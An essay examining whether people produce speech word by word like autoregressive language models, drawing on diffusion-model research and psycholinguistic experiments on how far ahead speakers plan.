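Humpback whale song also follows Zipf's law, as researchers reported in 2025, and so does Bengalese finch song. Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* (August 2026) describes the finch study, led by Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby and Kazuo Okanoya. Animal song has no obvious words to count, so the researchers first divided it into units. They used the method they had developed for whales, which was inspired by how babies are thought to find words in a stream of speech. Some sounds often follow each other, and a less common transition is more likely to mark a boundary. A program cut a few hundred samples of finch song at the uncommon transitions and counted the resulting pieces.

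Kirby thinks cultural learning may be the link between the three species. Young whales and many young songbirds learn their songs from others, much as children learn language. Zipfian frequencies help infants learn words, perhaps because a few very common units make it easier to hear where neighbouring units begin and end. On this explanation, the law exists because it helps learners, and it would help them however the singer or speaker puts a sequence together.

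The way the researchers cut the song matters because cutting can itself create a Zipfian distribution. English chopped up at every "e" has one, as does random typing. The animal results are informative only to the extent that the same method gives a different curve for scrambled song. The linguist Richard Futrell, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that "a million different things" can produce the law, which also describes the sizes of earthquakes, solar flares and cities. Still, he thinks Kirby and his colleagues are gradually building a case that the law is connected with learning.

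### Words, tokens or phrases

Researchers get similar curves from many units of language. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, counted words in long literary texts in four languages, first treating "sing" and "sang" as different words and then as forms of the same word. The law held over a wide range of frequencies both ways, although the exponent changed in a few texts. *Zipf's law revisited* extends the law to spoken dialogue and to units of syntax, conversation and nonverbal communication, and finds that the formula generally fits but the exponent varies.

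The unit counted can affect both the exponent and how well Zipf's law fits. In Mikhaylovskiy's human texts, Russian had a higher exponent than the western European languages when he counted words, but the difference disappeared when he counted tokens. The strings between one "e" and the next have an exponent of only 0.77. Some researchers have found that phrases fit a simple model of the law much better than single words do, but Piantadosi considers it unclear whether fixed-length sequences of words follow it.

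Barenholtz leaves open what the human equivalent of a token is, and Zipf's law can't settle the question. A speaker who retrieves "on the other hand" from memory as a single item makes one choice, while a speaker who builds it word by word makes four, but both produce the same word counts.

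## Fluent text from models that write in other orders

The three statistical facts fit rival theories about as well as they fit Barenholtz's, so more of his case depends on the claim that next-token prediction is enough to produce fluent language. He argues that it would therefore be surprising if people produced language some other way. But models that work differently can now write fluently too.

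### What the success of next-token prediction could show

The chain rule guarantees that next-word probabilities exist for any body of text, but not that anyone could learn them. A large network failed to learn the backward probabilities in the strings of prime numbers, even though those probabilities were well defined. The discovery about human language is that a network can learn its next-word probabilities from a finite amount of text and compute each one in a fraction of a second.

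This gives Barenholtz a better argument than fluency alone. Children also learn from a finite sample of language, and speakers also have to find their words quickly. If people built sentences in a completely different way, predicting their words one at a time might have been as infeasible as factoring large numbers. Models can do it, which could be a clue that people do something similar.

But next-token prediction also works on text that people did not write from start to finish. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) points out that programmers fill in missing pieces, revise earlier code in light of later code and work on separate blocks in parallel. Autoregressive models have still become very good at writing code. People also revise encyclopedia articles and books. Barenholtz could reply that programmers and authors still produce each new fragment from left to right. He may be right, but then his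 argument depends on left-to-right prediction being unusually easy to learn, and we can only judge that by comparing it with other ways of generating text.

### How a masked diffusion model writes a sentence

The best-developed alternative is the masked diffusion model, which learns by filling gaps. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA. For each training text, a program picks a number t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. When t is 0.1 it has nearly the whole text to go on, and when t is 0.95 it has almost nothing. Training reduces the average of

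(1 / t) × (total surprisal of the hidden tokens)

Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the average just because they have more gaps. Unlike an autoregressive model, the network can use the words on both sides of a gap.

To write, the program puts a row of masks after the user's request. Suppose the answer has six positions, counting the full stop, and the model fills two of them in each pass:

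| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The □ □ □ □ . |
| 2 | The dog □ the □ . |
| 3 | The dog chased the cat . |

In each pass, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once. The program keeps the two most probable predictions and masks the others again. In this example, the model assigns high probabilities to the first word and the full stop while its predictions for the words between them are still uncertain, and it fills in the verb last.

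Filling several positions at once can produce words that don't fit together. Suppose that after the second pass "chased the cat" and "ate the bone" are equally likely. The model then gives "chased" and "ate" a probability of 0.5 each, and "cat" and "bone" the same. If the program draws the two words independently, it will produce "ate the cat" or "chased the bone" half the time. Filling one position per pass avoids this, because the probabilities for the second word can depend on the first. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly use as many passes as there are tokens to get better results, although this gives up the speed of filling positions in parallel.

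A diffusion model that fills one position per pass chooses each token based on those already in place, as an autoregressive model does, but it can fill the positions in any order. Barenholtz could extend his theory to include such models. The theory would then also cover a speaker who chooses the verb first and the subject last, so it would no longer imply that people choose their words in the order they say them.

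### How well diffusion models write

LLaDA performed about as well as Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta. On a general knowledge test, LLaDA answered 65.9 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 65.4 per cent. On school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 70.7 per cent and Llama 53.1 per cent. LLaDA was worse at picking the most sensible continuation of a description, scoring 72.5 per cent to Llama's 79.1 per cent. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, but the texts were different, so the scores do not show which method is better. In conversation, LLaDA quoted the opening of a Robert Frost poem, translated it into Chinese and German, and wrote its own poem about life choices.

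In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion. The table gives percentage scores for the base models and for the versions trained further to follow instructions. The averages include several other tests.

| Test | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, instructed | Qwen2.5, instructed |
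|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The base models were level, but after instruction training the autoregressive model, Qwen2.5, led iLLaDA by ten points on average and by almost 19 in programming and competition mathematics. Nie and colleagues think the gap is largely because Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not.

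That may not be the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues made DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code, by converting the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder. The two base models averaged 52.6 and 52.2 per cent on a set of programming tests. After both were trained on the same instruction data, without reinforcement learning, the autoregressive model rose to 61.3 per cent and DiffuCoder only to 53.7. Reinforcement learning later raised DiffuCoder to 56.5. Diffusion models seem to gain less from instruction training, perhaps because developers have had much less practice with them.

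Other comparisons are more favourable to diffusion models. *Stable-DiffCoder* describes a diffusion model for code that reuses the data and training pipeline of Seed-Coder, an autoregressive model of the same size, and beats it on almost every test. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted autoregressive models into diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters. Companies also use diffusion models commercially, though most language models in use are still autoregressive, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

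So left-to-right generation is not necessary for fluent text. The remaining gaps in mathematics and programming hardly matter here, because Barenholtz's sufficiency argument is about fluency.

People probably resemble autoregressive models more than diffusion models in being much worse at recalling text backwards than forwards. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the line after it or the line before it, using 496 pairs of lines. GPT-4o, an autoregressive model from OpenAI, got 82.7 per cent right going forwards but only 34.3 per cent going backwards. LLaDA, a diffusion model, got 48.8 per cent forwards and 42.4 per cent backwards. Most people would presumably show a gap like GPT-4o's, just as they find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards. But people learn poems and alphabets by rehearsing them in one direction. They haven't rehearsed a new sentence,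 so their difficulty with reciting backwards doesn't tell us how they compose one.

### What it costs to learn every order

The best evidence that left-to-right order has an advantage is the computation needed for training. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure this advantage. They calculated how much computation an autoregressive model would need to match the loss that a diffusion model reached with a given amount. A diffusion model that could fill any position in the text needed 12.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model.

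Nearly all large diffusion models now work in blocks. They finish one block of tokens before starting the next, but fill the positions within a block in any order. The smaller the blocks, the closer this comes to writing from left to right, and with blocks of one token it would be ordinary autoregressive generation. Wang and colleagues tested several block sizes with a standard network and with a cheaper design that processes finished and masked text in separate parts of the network:

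| Block size (tokens) | Extra computation, standard network | Extra computation, cheaper design |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 times | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 times | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 7.8 times | 6.3 times |
| 8 | 5.9 times | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 4.1 times | 3.0 times |

Training takes less computation as the order gets closer to left to right, but this may be weaker evidence for Barenholtz than it appears, because models that write strictly backwards do almost as well as forward models. In English, writing backwards raised the loss by less than one per cent. For the diffusion model without blocks, Wang and colleagues' fitted curves imply a loss of about 2.78 nats, 17 per cent above the autoregressive model's 2.38 for the same amount of computation. The two studies used different texts and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that diffusion models need more computation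 for some reason other than their departure from left-to-right order.

A more likely reason is that they have to learn to predict words in every order. For a ten-word sentence, an autoregressive model has to learn ten kinds of prediction, one for each word given the words before it. A masked diffusion model may have to predict any of the ten words from any combination of the other nine. There are 2⁹ = 512 combinations for each word, which makes 10 × 512 = 5,120 kinds of prediction. A speaker who always chose the verb first would have only one order to learn.

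Computation may also be the wrong measure, because children hear far less language than these models are trained on and may be limited more by data. Nie and colleagues cite studies in which diffusion models outperformed autoregressive ones when both made many passes over a limited amount of text. Left-to-right prediction is therefore not the easiest to learn under all conditions. This is no reason to think that children learn like diffusion models, since children don't hear the same conversations dozens of times.

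### Which order diffusion models choose

Diffusion models that are free to start anywhere still tend to fill in text roughly from left to right. One of Gong and colleagues' measures of this tendency is how often a model fills the leftmost remaining gap. A model that fills four positions in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 does so in three of its four steps. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of positions. The global score is the share of all pairs in which the model fills the left position first, and the local score is the same share for neighbouring pairs. In this example, the scores are 5/6 (0.83) and 2/3 (0.67). On both scores, a random order averages 0.5 and a strict left-to-right order gets 1.

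The diffusion models that Xue and colleagues evaluated had global scores of about 0.88 to 0.97 but local scores of 0.58 to 0.66. The models filled in the text from left to right overall, but the order in which they filled neighbouring positions was close to random.

Some of these models were converted from autoregressive models and may have inherited the tendency from them. Gong and colleagues found that it is stronger in converted models, but LLaDA, which had no autoregressive training, shows it too. They conclude that text itself has some left-to-right structure, which diffusion models learn.

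The position of the prompt also matters. A model is usually most confident about gaps next to existing text, and in these tests that text was on the left. Gong and colleagues call this an entropy sink and attribute much of the left-to-right pattern to it. If the prompt came at the end, the same effect might make a model write from right to left, which would be easy to test.

The order is also easy to change. When Gong and colleagues raised DiffuCoder's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, the model varied its generation order as well as its choice of words, and it became more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. Reinforcement learning made it generate less strictly from left to right. All this makes the models' left-to-right tendency weak evidence about speakers, who often begin with something to say and no text to continue.

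Order affects how well a model predicts text. When Wang and colleagues scored their unrestricted diffusion model on predictions made in random order, it seemed to need 17.8 times as much computation as an autoregressive model. The figure was 12.8 when they scored the same model on predictions that started with the tokens it was most confident about.

Researchers studied the effects of generation order well before these models existed. In *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018) built a model that wrote each sentence in two passes, first a template with gaps and then the missing words. They tried several ways of dividing the words between the passes and found surprisingly large differences in quality. The model did best when it wrote function words, such as "the" and "of", in the first pass and content words in the second. For "The dog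 chased a cat", the template would be "The □ □ a □".

This order would be strange for a speaker. Someone who has just seen a dog chase a cat presumably has the dog, the chase and the cat in mind before choosing between "a" and "the". A model with no event to describe may do better to start with the grammatical frame, because function words are few and common. So the best order for a model need not be the one people use.

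### What a successful model can tell us about people

Linguists and psychologists disagree about whether the success of language models shows anything about human language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that models are hugely informative about the structure, learning and processing of language, but are not a complete theory of it.

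One objection to using language models as evidence about human language is that they are like submarines, which move underwater but teach us little about fish. Another is that they are like epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to describe the motions of the planets around the Earth. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't show what moves the planets. If neural networks can approximate any pattern, their success with language may be just as uninformative.

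Futrell and Mahowald reply that models have learned structures that many linguists thought they could not learn from statistics. One test compares the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that relied on the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. GPT-2 favoured the correct verb in all but a few sentences of this kind, while people produce the correct form about 85 per cent of the time. In 2015, a group of linguists and biologists argued that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. Models have since learned other relations between question words and the gaps they leave in a sentence.

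Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject even the middle position. Bolhuis also co-wrote the 2015 article. In their view, a model may sound like a human language user but can never be one. They argue that the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, while models analyse strings of words. They add that children need little input to learn a language and go through stages unlike anything in a model's training. They also contrast the 70 megawatts that one data centre needs for 100,000 processors with the brain's 20 watts.

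Bolhuis and colleagues disagree with Futrell and Mahowald mainly about impossible languages, which people supposedly cannot learn. Futrell and Mahowald cite the experiments in which GPT-2 models learned English better than scrambled versions of it, and take this as a sign that the models' biases partly match the structure of language. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences, which have no structure and so are not a language. With more orderly alterations, the differences were small or absent, and some models learned reversed English as well as ordinary English. Later experiments found a small but consistent advantage for forward English.

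If models can learn languages that people can't, their success with English is poor evidence that people learn or produce it in the same way. This counts against Barenholtz's strong claim, but models can still be useful to linguistics. If a model learns some structure from text alone, its success refutes the claim that no learner could, however much the model's hardware and training differ from a child's brain and experience.

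Nair and Phillips criticise Futrell and Mahowald on different grounds, using David Marr's three levels of analysis. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) describes these as the computational level (the problem), the algorithmic level (the procedure) and the implementational level (the physical machinery).

Adding 47 and 38 is a simple example. At the computational level, the problem is to find the sum, 85. One person might start on the right, adding 7 and 8, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Another might start on the left, adding 40 and 30 and then 15. These are different algorithms. Working through either one with a pencil or mentally would be different implementations. The answer is the same in each case, so it would not tell us where the person started.

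Nair and Phillips argue that the probabilities from language models belong to the computational level, meaning they can show which words people will find hard to process but not how people process them. In the 1960s, psychologists tried to explain a sentence's difficulty by the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation. The attempt became a cautionary tale, but some of its findings lasted. Nair and Phillips see the same risk in explaining difficulty by a word's probability, a single number that can mix different influences. Futrell and Mahowald themselves give the example of GPT-2, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the words in the first are more common.

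Futrell and Mahowald accept that people have tighter limits on memory and other resources than models do, and suggest building those limits into the models' predictions. Nair and Phillips would go further and specify the mental steps, using language models as one component where those models help. They point out that simpler, interpretable models have already explained some of the finer details of how people process sentences.

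### From several successful generators to one speaker

Marr's levels explain why sufficiency cannot establish the strong claim. Forward, backward and diffusion models all solve much the same problem, producing text like that of human writers, but they use different procedures. Someone who reasoned from success alone could use an argument of the same form as Barenholtz's to reach a different conclusion: diffusion models produce fluent language, so it would be extremely surprising if people did it any other way.

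These models therefore give us reason to revise Barenholtz's estimate of how surprising the success of autoregressive models would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone who knew only autoregressive models gave their success a probability of 0.95 if people choose words from left to right and 0.2 if they don't. The likelihood ratio would be 4.75, which is respectable evidence that people choose words from left to right. But next-token models also learn to write code, which programmers compose out of order, and other models learn from human text without generating it in the order people wrote it. So a network can evidently succeed without copying the author's procedure. If the 0.2 becomes 0.9, the ratio falls to about 1.06. Autoregressive training is more efficient, which might justify a slightly higher ratio, but not one anywhere near 4.75.

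The models' success still removes one reason to dismiss Barenholtz's theory, the claim that no word-by-word process could produce coherent language. The theory is therefore a serious candidate, though it now has competitors.

These models also all begin with a text to continue, so they leave unexplained how a person starts speaking without one. Someone who looks down the road and says "The bus is late" may have no preceding words to go on. Barenholtz could add what the speaker sees and wants to the context used to predict the first word. But then the speaker would have something like a message before speaking, and the disagreement would be about how much else the speaker had decided by then. Hesitations and slips of the tongue might reveal that, although the finished sentence doesn't.

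## How far ahead speakers plan

Someone who says "The bus is late" may have chosen every word before speaking, or only the first. Psychologists have studied this using slips of the tongue, reaction times, eye movements and recordings of brain activity. Their evidence suggests that people rarely prepare a whole utterance before they start, but often have a later word in mind before they say an earlier one. How much this counts against Barenholtz's theory depends on how much foresight it allows.

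### Lashley's argument against chains

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists explained skilled sequences as chains in which each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. On this view, speech is a chain of sounds or words. Lashley attacked this theory in his 1951 paper on serial order. He argued, among other things, that the same item can have many successors. He composed a sentence in which one sound occurs as "wright", "right", "rite" and "write" and is followed by a different word each time. If a fixed association ran from each item to the next, the speaker could not know which successor to choose.

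This rules out a chain in which only the latest item determines the next, but not a language model. A model that has written "The dog chased the" uses all four words to predict the fifth, so it doesn't have to continue as it did after the first "the". Barenholtz's theory avoids the problem in the same way, because he insists on a long memory.

Lashley also argued from speed. When people type or play an instrument, the next movement often comes too soon for feedback from the last one to have triggered it, as the psychologist Herbert Terrace recounts in *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*. That rules out a chain in which sensory feedback from each movement triggers the next. But a speaker could choose each word from an internal record of the words she has already chosen, without waiting to hear herself, so this argument doesn't count against Barenholtz's theory either.

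Errors are a harder problem for him. People sometimes produce an item too early, which suggested to Lashley that the items in a sequence are partly active before it begins and that something else puts them in order. A next-word mechanism that computed nothing about later words could make such errors only by coincidence. But language models sometimes do compute something about later words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had "rabbit" available as a rhyme before it started the line. The errors are therefore evidence against theories in which speakers begin a sentence with no idea how it will end, but not against every theory in which people choose their words in order.

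### From a message to a sentence

Most theories of speaking descend from the work of Kathryn Bock and Willem Levelt, whose book *Speaking* appeared in 1989. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates them with a speaker describing a picture of bees stinging a man. Her message contains the bees, the man, the stinging and who does what to whom, but it has no word order. She then selects words and a grammatical frame for them. English speakers like to mention people first, so she may settle on "A man is being stung by bees". Next she retrieves the sounds of the words, and finally moves her lips and tongue.

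In psychology, a lemma is a word that a speaker has selected but whose sounds she has not yet retrieved. People with a word on the tip of their tongue seem to be stuck at this point. An Italian speaker who can't recall the word for "pen" may still know that it is feminine and takes "la".

A speaker can plan further ahead at one stage of production than at another. She may already have the whole event in mind and have chosen "man" and a passive frame, but have prepared only the sounds of "a man". Most researchers think production is incremental, meaning that the speaker works on later parts of the utterance while she says earlier ones. According to the encyclopedia, the consensus is that people rarely, if ever, plan entire utterances before they start, even when they speak fluently. The main rival to Barenholtz's view is therefore the theory that speakers begin with a message and prepare several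 words at once.

People often need more than 900 milliseconds to name a picture they have not practised, and recognising the object takes less than 150 of them. Ferreira and Ferreira (2024) report in *Psycholinguistics* that the gap between turns in a conversation is typically only about 200 milliseconds. If finding the first word of a reply takes as long as naming a picture, the speaker has to start looking for it about 0.7 seconds before the other person stops talking.

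### Words that arrive too early

Speakers make a slip of the tongue roughly once per thousand words, whereas they pause or say "um" about once every twenty. Researchers have built up large collections of slips since the late 1960s. The linguist Victoria Fromkin recorded "a leading list" for "a reading list". This is an anticipation, because the speaker says the "l" of "list" a word early. In a perseveration, the speaker wrongly repeats an earlier sound, as in "pulled a pantrum" for "pulled a tantrum".

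In an exchange, two items swap places. Ferreira and Ferreira give the example "that log could use another fire", said by a speaker who meant "that fire could use another log". "Log" came out four words early. If speakers who slipped picked at random from, say, 50 nouns connected with fires, they would pick the noun due at the end of the sentence only once in 50 slips. Exchanges are too common in collections of speech errors for that, so "log" must already have been active when the speaker was choosing the first noun.

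The end of the sentence is also hard to explain from the preceding words alone. After "that log could use another", a speaker relying only on those words would look for something a log could use, or would stop and correct herself. This speaker said "fire", which makes little sense there. It was the noun she had meant to say earlier, and it took the place meant for "log".

When speakers accidentally swap two words, the words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, such as two nouns. In counts that the psychologist Merrill Garrett published in 1980, about four in five word exchanges crossed a phrase boundary, while almost nine in ten sound exchanges, such as "darn bore" for "barn door", stayed within a phrase. So speakers seem to plan words from distant parts of a sentence at the same time, but sounds only from nearby parts.

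Another of Garrett's examples suggests when the swap happens. Someone who meant to say "a weekend for maniacs" said "a maniac for weekends". The plural ending stayed in place, but according to lecture slides from UCSD, its sound changed from the "s" in "maniacs" to the "z" in "weekends". The speaker must have swapped the two nouns before working out how to pronounce the ending.

People who collect slips of the tongue mostly write down the ones they happen to notice, and a comical exchange is easier to notice than a slightly wrong word, so the counts may exaggerate how common exchanges are. But the fact that exchanges occur at all matters more to the argument about planning than how often they occur.

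In 1997, Gary Dell, Lisa Burger and William Svec studied slips under controlled conditions by having people repeat tongue twisters. They calculated anticipations as a share of anticipations and perseverations combined. With practice, people made fewer errors, and this share rose. In an invented example, a speaker who goes from 30 errors of each kind to 12 anticipations and 6 perseverations raises the share from 50 to 67 per cent. Dell and colleagues proposed that practice strengthens the links between a speaker's plan and the coming sounds, so that upcoming sounds compete with the present one more than past sounds do.

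An autoregressive model could easily produce perseverations, since its earlier output is part of its input. Anticipations require information about what is coming. The people in this experiment had that information because they knew each tongue twister before they said it. We can therefore learn from their slips how a speaker carries out a plan, but not how much of a new sentence people plan.

### How much people prepare before they start

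Researchers study how far ahead speakers plan by making one part of a sentence harder and measuring how long people take to begin speaking. If a difficult word at the end delays the beginning, the speaker must have done some work on that word before speaking. Bock (1996) discusses the main obstacle, which is that experimenters can't control what goes into production as easily as what goes into comprehension. They usually address this by having everyone describe the same pictures.

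Some of these experiments found that speakers prepare very little before they start talking. In 1997, Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri gave Dutch speakers a phrase such as "het water" ("the water") and asked what they were looking for, to which they answered "ik zoek het water" ("I seek the water"). The delay before speaking depended only on the complexity of the first phonological word, a unit made up of a content word and the small unstressed words pronounced with it. But when speakers had time to prepare carefully, the complexity of the whole sentence affected the delay.

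Marc Brysbaert and colleagues got a similar result with arithmetic in 1998. They asked French and Dutch speakers to add a one-digit and a two-digit number. The French for 25 starts with the twenty, while the Dutch starts with the five. The French speakers began their answers 56 milliseconds sooner when the problem was 21 + 4 than when it was 4 + 21, and the Dutch speakers began 51 milliseconds sooner with 4 + 21. Both groups apparently looked first for the part of the answer they had to say first. When they typed their answers in digits, which go in the same order in both languages, the difference between the groups disappeared. The result is good evidence for a small planning scope, and a word-by-word theory predicts it.

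Other experiments found that people prepare a phrase before they start speaking. Mark Smith and Wheeldon (1999) had speakers describe moving pictures with sentences like "The dog and the hat move above the tree" or "The dog moves above the hat and the tree". Both start with the phonological word "the dog", but speakers took longer to begin the first kind, where the opening phrase is "the dog and the hat".

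In *Lexical availability and grammatical encoding scope during spoken sentence production*, Wheeldon, Ohlson and colleagues showed speakers one of the pictures they had to name in advance on half of the trials. When speakers could not predict where that picture's name would come in the sentence, previewing the second picture helped them start sooner only if its name was in the first phrase. When they could predict the position, the preview helped whether or not the name was in the first phrase. Speakers can therefore prepare beyond the first phrase when they know it will be useful.

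How far ahead speakers plan also depends on the stage of planning. In 1996, Antje Meyer had Dutch speakers produce short sentences with two nouns while they heard a distracting word. Speakers started later when the distractor was related in meaning to either noun, but a distractor that sounded like one of the nouns interfered only if that noun came first. Speakers had evidently begun choosing both nouns but had prepared the sounds of only the first. This matches slips of the tongue, in which misplaced words move further than misplaced sounds. Estimates of the minimum scope of sound planning range from a single speech sound to a phonological word, according to a UCLA course handout.

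Eye movements show the timing in more detail. In *What the Eyes Say About Speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked people's gaze as they described simple events. Speakers started looking at each thing less than a second before naming it. For the picture of the bees, the encyclopedia describes a speaker who looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", then looks at the bees while saying "A man is stung by". Speakers look longer at things whose names are harder to retrieve.

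So people seem to find the nouns one at a time, just before they need them, much as Barenholtz would expect. But Griffin and Bock also found that speakers' first eye movements resembled those of people who only had to work out what was happening. Speakers grasped the event quickly and chose the subject of the sentence accordingly, instead of starting with whatever they noticed first. They knew what they wanted to say before they had most of the words. The pictures may also have encouraged late word choice, because the bees stay on the screen until the speaker needs them, whereas in conversation she often has to remember what she was going to say.

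### When speakers choose the verb

A sentence's verb largely determines which other phrases the sentence needs, so speakers might have to choose the verb early. In 1975, James Lindsley asked people to describe pictures of one person acting on another. They started speaking after they knew the verb but before they had encoded the object of the action. In 1998, Herbert Schriefers and colleagues found no evidence that speakers chose the verb before starting German sentences that ended with it.

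Shota Momma, Robert Slevc and Colin Phillips (2016) may have found the reason by studying Japanese, which normally puts the verb last. Speakers described pictures while ignoring a printed verb. A printed verb similar in meaning to the one they need slows people down if they are selecting their verb when they see it. It delayed sentences that began with the object but not sentences that began with the subject. Speakers had apparently started selecting the verb before they said the object, but not before they said the subject.

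In a 2018 study of English, the same researchers found that how far ahead speakers plan also depends on the verb. Speakers planned the verb before the subject when something happens to the subject, as in "The octopus is boiling", but not when the subject does something, as in "The octopus is swimming", even though the verb comes last in both sentences. A theory in which each word follows from the preceding ones doesn't explain this difference. It makes sense if speakers plan a verb together with the thing it affects.

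These are the clearest experimental signs that people don't always select words in the order they say them. But interference doesn't show that a speaker has made her final choice, because she may have several verbs in mind and still be able to switch.

Speakers often need to plan at the next clause boundary too. In 1982, Marilyn Ford found that speakers paused for more than 200 milliseconds before about a fifth of the clauses in spontaneous speech. In 1988, Virginia Holmes had people talk freely and then had others read their words aloud. The speakers paused before relative and complement clauses (such as "that he left" in "She said that he left"), but the readers did not, so the pauses must have come from composing the clauses, not pronouncing them.

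In *Planning ahead*, Konopka (2011) writes that speakers need to plan at least a message they can put into words and a linguistic starting point. She finds the upper limit harder to determine, partly because planning scope varies so much.

### The same sums with and without a deadline

Some of this variation is under the speaker's control. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, asked people to add two two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 26. One group of 32 said only the sum, another said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". The third group could have started at once and calculated while saying "The answer is".

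People waited until they had the complete sum before speaking, even when it came at the end of the sentence. The three groups waited almost equally long, averaging 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds. In every group, people took about 200 milliseconds longer when the tens were hard to add and about 270 milliseconds longer when the ones were hard.

In a second experiment, 50 people all used the form "The answer is forty-seven", but a bar on the screen shrank as they worked and a loud beep sounded if it ran out. It lasted between two and four seconds. For the same problems, their performance compares with that of the earlier group as follows:

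| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Duration of "The answer is" | 460 ms | 750 ms |
| Correct answers | 94% | 96% |

The deadline cut the delay by more than two thirds without making the answers less accurate. People did part of the calculation while talking, and they stretched out "The answer is" more when the sum was hard. They finished the sentence about 1.1 seconds sooner after the problem appeared than the group without a deadline. Some of that gain may have come from the display, since the problem stayed on the screen in the second experiment but disappeared in the first.

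Even under the deadline, people started slightly later when the ones digits were hard to add (647 milliseconds against 621), though these digits supplied the last word of the sentence. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how incremental to be, but that they plan to some extent even when hurrying. The first conclusion is much more secure than the second, which rests on a 26-millisecond difference that could also come from looking at harder digits.

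Arithmetic is an unusual topic because people knew what form the sentence would take and lacked only a number, while in conversation they usually know roughly what they mean and have to find the words. Still, the result makes it risky to infer how production works from a single task, since an experiment in which people are told to hurry will show less planning than one in which they can wait.

### Recordings from the brain during production

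If a speaker has a later word ready, her brain activity should contain information about it. Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, looked for this in ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients first named six cartoon characters, including Dracula, a nurse and a chicken. The researchers used these recordings to train classifiers, computer programs that learned to recognise the pattern of activity for each name. The patients then described scenes in response to questions like "Who poked whom?" or "Who was poked by whom?", and the researchers used the classifiers to detect which names were active from moment to moment.

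In active sentences like "The chicken poked Dracula", the classifiers detected each noun as the patient said it. In passive sentences like "Dracula was poked by the chicken", they detected both nouns throughout. The areas mainly responsible were two neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe, one favouring the subject and the other the object. Morgan and colleagues think speakers need extra working memory to override the habit of mentioning the doer first.

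Detecting a noun before the patient says it is evidence of preparation, while detecting it afterwards is evidence of memory, and both kinds of evidence appeared in the passive sentences. These sentences came from only seven of the ten patients, because the other three produced hardly any passives. The patients had also named both characters just before each scene, so the names were fresh in their minds, though this was equally true of the active sentences.

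The active sentences, which are more common, look more like word-by-word production. But a classifier can miss a word that is present. Morgan and colleagues found that names were easiest to detect around the moment of speaking, regardless of which part of the earlier activity the classifiers were trained on. They warn that the method is more likely to miss information at earlier times.

In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) studied typing, which disturbs brain recordings less than speech does. They recorded the magnetic or electrical brain activity of 35 skilled typists from outside the head. Before each word was typed, information about the context appeared in the recordings first, followed by information about the word, its syllables and finally its letters. Theories of production predict this order.

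A word took 0.8 seconds to type on average, but the researchers could detect it in brain activity from 1.5 seconds before typing began until 1.4 seconds after it ended. They could detect up to five successive letters at once. The pattern of activity for each letter kept changing, which may be how the brain keeps neighbouring letters distinct.

The study is better evidence about the order and overlap of the stages than about how far ahead people plan new sentences. The typists appeared to have each word in mind nearly two words in advance, but they had just read and memorised the sentences, so they knew all the words before they started. Neighbouring words are also related, so activity before "bone" may partly reflect "dog", and a method that uses word meanings could mistake one for the other.

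In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (2026), Krasa, Kunz and colleagues found a much shorter planning range for articulation. They recorded from tiny electrodes in the brains of two people with ALS, a disease that had impaired their speech. The participants heard nonsense words like "kahnahshah", waited for a signal and then tried to say them. Before the signal, activity in some areas already contained information about all three consonants.

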